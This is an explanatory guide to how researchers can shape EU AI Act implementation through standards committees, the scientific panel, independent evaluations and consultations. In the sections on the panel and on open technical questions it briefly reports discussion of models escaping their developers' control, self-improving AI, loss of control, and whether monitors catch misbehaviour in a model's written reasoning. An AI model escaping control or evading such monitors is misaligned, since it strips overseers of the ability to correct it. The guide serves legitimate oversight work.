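The Omnibus also requires a new request for standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together. For example, the maker of an infusion pump with an AI safety component could follow one set of tests and keep one file instead of two.

The European Parliament and Council want the Commission to make this request "without undue delay". But their recital says the new documents should build on standards that the Commission has already cited, and the only one for the AI Act is EN 18286. Experts could start by comparing how the two sets of rules define risk, but they will struggle to combine tests that do not exist yet.

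### Turning a legal phrase into a test

Article 15(4) requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Two competent engineers could disagree indefinitely about whether the Lisbon tool meets this. M/613 asks for standards with testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria", where applicable, so the drafters have to make the phrase more specific. For the Lisbon tool, they could do so in five steps:

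1. Choose a fault. Applicants often send scanned CVs, and the software that reads them may lose letters or mix up columns.
2. Decide what the fault should not change. Here, it is whether the tool puts the applicant on the shortlist.
3. Fix the test. The company runs the same CVs twice, once clean and once damaged.
4. Require a limit before the test begins, so that the company cannot choose one that fits the result.
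5. Specify what the company must record, so that an authority can repeat the test.

An invented clause might then read:

> The provider shall test the system on at least 500 representative inputs, each with and without the specified fault. The provider shall record the percentage of inputs for which the fault changes the system's decision. This percentage shall not exceed the limit the provider set before testing.

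Two testers using the same CVs should now get the same result. The clause still lets the provider set the limit, which is the most contentious number. The real draft on risk management is similar. According to DIN, it requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable but does not specify acceptable levels.

Standards also tend to lag behind research. M/613 defines the "state of the art" as what people in the field accept as good practice, which need not include the latest experimental work. A new robustness test therefore has a better chance of being included in a standard if several groups have already used it.

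### A sample comment

Standards committees collect comments in a form with a row for each point. The usual columns identify the clause and the type of comment (general, technical or editorial), explain the problem and propose a change. The committee adds its reply in the last column. There is no separate column for evidence, so it goes with the explanation. Here is a comment on the invented clause:

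| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clause | 7.3, second and third sentences |
| Type | Technical |
| Problem | The clause sets one limit for all inputs together. A system can pass even if faults often change its decisions about a small group. |
| Evidence | We tested a CV-ranking tool on 500 CVs with a limit of 3%. Faults changed 10 decisions, or 2%, so the tool passed. Eight of the 10 were among the 50 applicants with foreign qualifications, a rate of 16%. For everyone else the rate was 0.4%. We attach the data and code. |
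| Replacement text | "The provider shall record this percentage separately for each group that the risk assessment identifies as likely to be affected differently. For each group, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval shall not exceed the limit that the provider set before testing." |

The replacement would make testing more expensive. With only 50 CVs in a group, the upper end of the interval is about 7% even if the fault changes no decisions, so the tool would fail a 3% limit. Even then, the company would need about 125 CVs in each group to pass. Small companies would probably object, so the commenter could prepare a compromise, such as a higher limit for small groups.

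Exact wording matters because committees have little time for each comment. If the London meeting had discussed all 1,288 comments on EN 18286 in five eight-hour days, each would have had less than two minutes. An editor can quickly accept a ready-made sentence, but someone else has to write the solution if the comment is only that the clause "needs more work on fairness".

### How to take part

#### Commenting at enquiry

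The cheapest way to take part is to comment during a public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can do this, even without joining the national body, according to ETUC's newsletter of December 2025. The national body collects the comments and decides which to send on, so it helps to contact the responsible committee early.

The draft may cost money. DIN sells the risk management draft from €173.40, and DIN (2026) lists the cybersecurity draft from €149.80. The British body, BSI, accepts comments online through its page *BS EN 18228 AI Risk Management* and offers a template to people who have difficulty with the website.

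Some enquiries attract little attention in smaller countries. At one point, Lithuania's enquiry page for prEN 18282 listed no comments. A careful submission there might make up much of the national body's comments.

#### Joining a national committee

Experts who want to shape a draft before enquiry need to join the national committee that follows JTC 21. The committee can nominate them to the European working groups, and it prepares the country's vote. In Luxembourg, 28 delegates follow the work and have access to European and international drafts. In its slides, JTC 21 asks for people with technical, societal and sector expertise, and particularly for people who can write and build consensus.

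The time required depends on how many drafts an expert follows. Between early January and mid-March 2026, the meetings listed in ETUC's newsletter took up to 16 days: a three-day workshop in Delft, five shorter sessions on individual drafts, the London week and a three-day plenary. Someone who followed only quality management would have needed about eight of those days, plus time to read comments. Many of the meetings were online or hybrid, which reduces travel costs.

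National bodies set their own membership fees, so researchers may want to ask about them before applying. Researchers can also apply for EU funding. The European Commission says the StandICT programme has provided over €7 million to more than 900 experts, an average of roughly €7,800 each. That would pay for travel and some working time, but not a salaried position.

Researchers who join a committee may not circulate its unfinished drafts. They can publish an independent test method, but not the working text it responds to. Final standards are easier to obtain. In 2024 the Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, and people can ask the EU institutions for a copy.

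#### Joining through a liaison organisation

European organisations can take part directly as partners or liaisons, which lets them comment and send experts to meetings but not vote. JTC 21 has 17 of them, according to adamleonsmith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, including ETUC, ANEC (a consumer organisation) and Equinet (a network of equality bodies).

Research projects can also qualify for liaison status. JTC 21 has granted it to COBALT, an EU-funded project on cybersecurity certification. A consortium that develops evaluation methods could include liaison work in its funding application, so that the grant pays for attending meetings.

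ETUC (2026) told other committee officers that influencing a standard is challenging and that only "professional" standardisers can afford to participate. To affect votes, it would have to work through the national bodies, but it does not have 34 experts to send to them. It has a formal right to give an opinion on a draft, but this does little more than highlight its position.

### Who should make the value judgements

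Most of the choices in a standard for lifts concern engineering, but a standard for the Lisbon tool also affects how many qualified applicants a company may wrongly reject, and whether that number may be higher for some groups. Critics object that a private committee should not settle such questions.

They also object to the committee's membership. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that had criticised the Code's drafting, counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies. The committee's own survey that spring counted 195 eligible participants and received 146 replies. Such counts are only a rough guide to influence, because consultants may have public clients, national bodies hold the votes, and membership changes. But working groups draft by consensus, which favours people whose employers pay them to attend every meeting.

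Large companies also have different influence from small ones, so a committee where industry holds most of the seats can still neglect a company like the Lisbon one. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) reports interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI, including Mistral, and examines the difficulties that standards create for start-ups and smaller firms.

After a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into whether the Commission ensures that AI standards are developed in a transparent, inclusive and accountable way. The Ombudsman's announcement, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, notes that the standards bodies will have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

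CEN and CENELEC reply that JTC 21 has the widest participation in the history of European AI standardisation, and that enquiries remain open to everyone. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the start. The Commission's request, M/613, requires CEN and CENELEC to recruit experts on fundamental rights and to report every three months on how small companies and civil society took part. The Commission also checks each standard against the Act before citing it.

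These replies address the complaint about access better than the complaint about values. But permission to comment is of limited use to a group that cannot afford to attend the meetings. *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, from the EESC, an EU advisory body, calls for funding as well as simpler access.

If the standard leaves out acceptable levels, the Lisbon company, rather than a committee, decides how many mistakes are acceptable, and the applicants have no more say than before. A standard could require the company to consult the people affected, record its reasons for the limit it chose and show them to the authority. If the EU wants one limit for everyone, the legislators or the Commission should set it openly, because they are accountable for the choice in a way that JTC 21 is not.

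### Standards for general-purpose models

M/613 covers only high-risk systems, and the Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. *Standard Setting*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, notes that the Commission may request standards for other parts of the Act later. Article 40(2) requires it to request them for Chapter V "as applicable", which leaves it considerable discretion over timing.

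The Commission also cannot write common specifications for general-purpose AI models under Article 41 unless it has first asked the European standards bodies to draft a standard. Until then, its remaining option is to set common rules under Article 56.

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a cited standard would give a provider like the Californian company a presumption of conformity, which the Code of Practice does not. If the Commission doubted the company's assessment of hospital attacks, it would have to show why the company had broken the law despite following the standard. The Code would also matter much less for any duty the standard covered.

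Independent chairs wrote the Code and could overrule objections, while a standard would need consensus in a working group and enough votes from national bodies. Researchers outside Europe were able to help write the Code, but would find it harder to take part in writing a standard.

A presumption would help where good practice changes slowly. If the Commission requested a standard in January 2027 and it took as long as EN 18286, it would be ready in mid-2030. That delay might be acceptable for documentation formats, incident reports or the way developers count training compute. It would be risky for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a company could gain the presumption by using methods that evaluators had already found to miss important capabilities.

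In November 2026, CEN and CENELEC approved the European Agile Specification, a quicker type of document that is not specific to AI. Article 40 gives the presumption of conformity only to harmonised standards, so an agile specification might have to serve as a trial version of a later standard.

Energy use would be a sensible place to start. Article 40(2) requires the Commission's request to cover the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models, but none of the ten subjects in M/613 mentions energy. JTC 21 is nevertheless drafting a standard, prEN 18287, on the environmental impact of AI systems. Researchers who can measure the energy used in training could contribute to that draft now, and their methods would be available if the Commission later asked for a standard on models.

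## Advising, testing and giving evidence to the AI Office

The Commission has not requested a standard for general-purpose models, so researchers who study these models have to influence the rules in other ways. These range from responding to a consultation, which can take a few days, to serving a two-year term on the scientific panel, which rules out a job with a provider.

| Route | Who is eligible | Work and time | What it can change |
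|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Experts with a PhD or equivalent experience who are independent of providers | Two-year renewable term alongside another job | The AI Office's questions, its methods and its choice of models to examine |
| Independent evaluator | Experts independent of providers, with good information security | One evaluation at a time, probably several weeks | Evidence for orders and fines |
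| Technical tender | Organisations that meet the tender's conditions | As long as the contract runs | The tests and tools the AI Office uses |
| Public consultation | Usually anyone | A few days of writing, within a window of some weeks | Wording of guidelines, templates and implementing acts |
| Commissioned study | Researchers whom the Commission hires | Usually months | How the Commission interprets or measures something |
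| Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service | Its staff, and outside experts it hires | A job or a single study | Measurement methods; support for the panel |
| Job at the AI Office or a national authority | Normally EU citizens for Commission posts; national rules elsewhere | Full-time | Which companies the authority questions, and about what |

### The scientific panel

The Commission opened applications for the panel in June 2025 and appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required expertise in at least one listed area, such as testing models, assessing cyber risks or verifying providers' claims about compute.

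*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four-fifths of the members to be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, so at most 12 seats can go to other nationals. Going by the nationalities that the European Commission lists, experts from countries including Canada, China, the United Kingdom and the United States hold 11 of those seats.

Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term. Earlier ties do not exclude them, but they must declare the past five years of jobs, consultancy and research funding, including money that went to their institution. The Commission publishes these declarations. The call applied the ban to providers of any AI system, which could, read literally, exclude a professor whose university sells a small AI tool, but the regulation appears to limit the ban to ties that could affect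 the expert's independence.

Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code of Practice's safety chapter, are on the panel. They know what the drafters intended, but the panel also needs members who have no reason to defend that text.

The current term ends in mid-2028. The last selection took almost a year, so the next call could open in 2027 unless the Commission renews most of the members. The Commission can fill vacancies from a reserve list of applicants who met the criteria but did not get a seat.

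The Commission pays members for tasks the AI Office requests and covers their travel. Members can also start work on their own initiative, but the regulation provides no pay for it.

#### The panel's first months

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting with Commissioner Virkkunen. The members discussed models that had escaped their developers' control, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI that improves itself.

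The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission does not say which questions came from the panel.

At its first in-person meeting, on 23 November, the panel planned work in five areas: evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, weapons risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and loss of control.

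Researchers outside the panel can contribute through a hearing. If at least three members want one, the chair can ask the panel's secretariat, which the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre run together, to organise it. A researcher with a relevant result could therefore write to members who work on the same risk. The secretariat must publish a list of participants and the hearing's conclusions.

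#### How a qualified alert works

A qualified alert is the panel's formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows one when the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk.

Suppose a panel member reads that a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP matches the best models at programming and science. Its developer has not notified the Commission, because the model is below the 10^25 threshold. An alert would then go through these steps:

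1. The member drafts the alert, with the provider's point of contact, the facts and the reasons for concern.
2. A majority of all members, at least 31 of the 60, votes for it.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or require measures. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more details first.
4. If the Office decides to act, it informs the AI Board, and three panel members advise the Commission on the measures. Otherwise it closes the alert.

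An alert does not oblige the Office to act. The Office can close an alert without giving the panel reasons, but it must explain why if it refuses a panel request for information.

Such a request needs the support of at least 20 members. If the AI Office agrees, the Commission obtains the documents from the provider, but only the member leading the task and the others assigned to it, usually two, may see them. As many as 57 members might therefore have to vote on an alert without reading the main evidence. The three who have read it could describe its strength in general terms, but the others would have to trust them.

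Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models in the year before its enforcement powers began, but the panel did not exist for the first ten months of that year. The Commission's account of the November 2026 meeting mentions no alerts.

### Testing models for the Commission

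The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Article 4 of its regulation on enforcement proceedings, European Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, allows it to choose them in four ways:

- through a call for expressions of interest
- from a standing list drawn up after such a call
- directly from the scientific panel
- through a procurement procedure

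Under Article 3, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the provider under evaluation or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. If the evaluation started on 1 March 2027, a laboratory that had tested a model for the Californian company or worked for a competitor in June 2026 would have to declare that contract.

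A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment because of the objection only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria. This makes it harder for a provider to delay an evaluation by challenging every evaluator.

Experts also need adequate information security, which may be a bigger obstacle for a small university group than the rules on contracts. The regulation lets experts rely on someone else's security arrangements, so the group could work at a better-protected institution.

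#### Evaluators whom providers hire

The Code requires many providers to hire outside evaluators themselves, and the AI Office is developing a system to score those evaluators' qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) gave experts nine days in June to apply for a workshop on the subject, and nineteen organisations took part in July. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, they suggested clearer criteria for financial and managerial independence, and the Office answered their questions and concerns in a report in October.

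The scoring system does not apply to experts whom the Commission appoints. A laboratory that tests models for providers gains experience the Commission needs, but its contracts with those providers count against it. If the Commission rejected everyone with a recent contract, it would exclude many of the most experienced evaluators, but if it accepted them all, a laboratory could judge a company that it hopes will hire it again.

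The Commission's case-by-case approach is sensible but leaves a gap. Evaluators must stay independent while they work for the Commission, but Article 3 does not restrict what they do afterwards, so an evaluator could negotiate a contract with a provider soon after reporting on its model. Outside experts who see the Commission's file on a provider's behalf must report certain new jobs for three years. Extending that rule to the Commission's evaluators would at least make such moves visible.

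Another conflict could arise if a panel member who argued for an alert about a model later became its evaluator. The Commission must check whether the appointment would affect the member's work on the panel and, if so, give that work to someone else. It should also ask whether the member can evaluate the model with an open mind, because the provider will raise that question.

### Tenders, studies, consultations and jobs

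The AI Office also buys technical help. In its FAQ, the European Commission mentions a call for tenders on AI safety, divided into lots that bidders can win separately. One lot covered the safety and security of AI agents. Tenders suit groups that can build a test and maintain it for years. A research group with one good method but no administrative staff could join a larger bidder.

Commissioned studies, such as those on Commitment 8 and compute thresholds, are usually smaller. They are not binding, but officials may consult them when a rule is unclear.

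Consultations cover draft laws and practical documents. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, responded to one draft law with its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). According to Uuk, the Commission is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for assessing how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. Some deployers, such as public bodies, will have to use the template from December 2027. A researcher who has studied biased hiring or benefit decisions could suggest questions for it.

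A job at the AI Office gives a researcher the most regular influence on its work. The Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The seven full-time testing teams estimated earlier would occupy 35 of them, at five people per team, so a few more specialists could noticeably increase how much the Office can test.

National authorities also need technical staff and can ask the scientific panel for help. The AI Office must decide on a request within two weeks of receiving all the details.

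### Technical questions that affect the rules

Researchers can be most useful where a legal decision depends on something that nobody can yet measure well.

| Question | Where it matters | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Does a model below 10^25 FLOP match the most advanced ones? | Designation; qualified alerts | Results for both models with the same tools and budget |
| Did the testers find everything the model can do? | Evaluations under Article 55 | How scores change with better tools, more attempts or fine-tuning |
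| Is a provider's compute figure true? | Notification | Ways to check logs and hardware records without exposing trade secrets |
| Can people still detect bad behaviour from a model's written reasoning? | Risk mitigation under Article 55 | How often monitors catch misbehaviour that testers planted |
| How much danger can a cheap fine-tune add? | The one-third rule for modified models | Risk tests before and after fine-tuning, at several levels of compute |

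Some of these questions need new measurements, while others mainly need existing results in a comparable form. Developers report evaluations in many different ways, often without the prompts or settings. The 2026 guidance for outside evaluators on the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) website therefore covers both how testers generate a model's output and how they score it.

The Code also leaves unclear how much access outside evaluators need. More access could help them find dangerous abilities and avoid overestimating others, but it increases the chance of a leak. A study that ran the same test through an API, with internal access and with the weights could show where extra access stops improving the result.

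### From a result to a two-page submission

Suppose a university laboratory compares a 70-billion-parameter model with a leading model. The smaller model's developer reports that training took 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The laboratory gives both models the same 200 programming and science tasks, first without tools, then with tools and up to €5 of computing per task. The figures here are invented.

| | Smaller model | Leading model | Lead of the leading model, with 95% interval |
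|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 62 solved (31%) | 104 solved (52%) | 21 points (12 to 30) |
| With tools | 118 solved (59%) | 124 solved (62%) | 3 points (−7 to 13) |

The gap almost disappears when the models can use tools, so the choice of test could decide whether the Commission treats the smaller model as having systemic risk. The next time the Commission consults on its guidelines, the laboratory could submit the following:

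| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Provision | The guidelines' section on models with systemic risk; Article 51(1) and Annex XIII, point (e) |
| Claim | Tests without tools can hide the fact that a model below 10^25 FLOP performs close to the most advanced models. |
| Wording sought | "When comparing a model with the most advanced models, the Commission will consider results obtained with the tools that users can be expected to have, and with the same budget for each model." |
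| Evidence | The table of results, one paragraph on the method, and a link to the tasks, prompts, settings and outputs |
| Uncertainty | With tools, the leading model could still be 13 points ahead. The tasks cover only programming and science. We could not verify the developer's compute figure. Our estimate from its hardware is 6 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. |
| Interests | We have had no funding from AI providers, or contracts with them, in the past five years. |

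The first three parts and the table of results should fit on the first page, since some officials may read no further. The method, uncertainty and interests can go on the second. International guidance hosted by the UK AISI advises evaluators to describe each evaluation separately, include uncertainty estimates and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposed template for reporting AI audits, adds that auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

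If the smaller model's true compute is above 10^25 FLOP, its developer should have notified the Commission. The laboratory could send the range for that model's compute separately, directly to the AI Office, because this evidence concerns one company's compliance and would have little effect in a consultation on general wording.

The laboratory could also send its result to members of the scientific panel as grounds for an alert, replacing the proposed wording with the provider's point of contact and the reasons for thinking that the model meets the conditions in Article 51. Some members might want stronger evidence first, because a 13-point lead would make it hard to argue that the models match. Using about 750 tasks would reduce the margin of error to about 5 points either way.

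Here is a response based on the same research that officials would probably ignore:

> Compute is an outdated proxy for risk. We urge the Commission to adopt a broader approach that is based on science and keeps up with new developments. Our attached 60-page paper shows that small models are now extremely powerful.

An official could agree with all of this and still not know which sentence of the guidelines to change. The response does not explain how the authors tested the models, and the official would have to search the paper for the relevant result. The request to replace the 10^25 threshold also goes too far, because the threshold is in the Act itself and the Commission cannot replace it by revising its guidelines.

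### What advisers can publish

Panel members and the Commission's evaluators must keep what they learn from providers confidential. The Commission publishes the panel's opinions, except where this would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's "strategic interests". The regulation does not define "strategic interests", so members cannot be sure in advance how much of an opinion the public will see.

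These rules are a particular problem for junior researchers, who need publications. Someone could spend six months on an evaluation that affects a major decision and have nothing to show a hiring committee. The Code's limit on how long companies may delay outside evaluators' findings does not help, because it covers only evaluators who get access from a company under the Code.

A researcher can reduce the problem by developing a method on open models and publishing it before applying it to a confidential model. Providers could then train their models on the published tasks, so the researcher should keep a second set of tasks private. It also helps to agree in writing beforehand on what a paper can include, such as the method and the number of models tested.

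Confidentiality is a problem for the AI Office too, because outsiders cannot find its evaluators' mistakes without seeing how they reached a result. The Office could publish a short account of each evaluation's method once the test is no longer in use.

### Whether the input changes the text

The panel's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest documented case of technical advice reaching an official document, and the Commission confirmed the panel's contribution. But the advice changed the questions in an investigation, which is easier than changing a rule.

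Influence on rules is harder to trace. The Commission consulted on its draft regulation for the scientific panel in October 2024. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) lists changes in the final text, including to how the panel works and how much support national authorities receive. Readers cannot tell from the two versions who asked for the changes.

The guidelines on general-purpose models also changed after a consultation that ended on 22 May 2025. The Commission's preliminary approach would have treated a large update as a possible new model if it used enough compute and significantly changed the model's risks. Under the final guidelines, all versions that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run count as one model. This rule is simpler to apply but gives less weight to a sudden change in risk after pre-training.

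The Commission does not always follow the advice it pays for. It has not adopted several recommendations from the outside experts who studied compute thresholds, including a higher threshold. Another of these recommendations, to leave out all synthetic data generation when counting compute, conflicted with a recital of the Act, so advisers should check whether the law allows what they recommend.

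In November 2024, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues proposed four standards for evaluations under the Act: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability (roughly, whether other organisations can run the test). The final Code requires the first three. Its drafters may have taken them from the proposal, but scientists in many fields already used the same terms, so the similar wording doesn't prove influence.

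Evaluators had an earlier chance to shape the rules on testing. According to the European Commission, more than 70 organisations attended an AI Office workshop in December 2024 that helped to form the office's Network of Evaluators. At a second workshop in April 2025, participants reviewed one another's evaluations. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that the reviews would inform the coming implementing act. That act, adopted in July 2026, contains detailed rules on access to models and on evaluators' independence, but no method for judging whether an evaluation is good. The reviews may have influenced the act's broad rules on access, but participants cannot tell because its recitals do not mention the workshops.

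The AI Office could make such influence easier to see by publishing each proposal with a short reply, as standards committees already do. Its written answers to the July 2026 workshop come close to this. Replying individually to thousands of comments would take too long, but the Office could group similar ones and explain why it accepted or rejected each group. Contributors would then know whether to improve their evidence, change their proposal or take it to someone with the power to adopt it.
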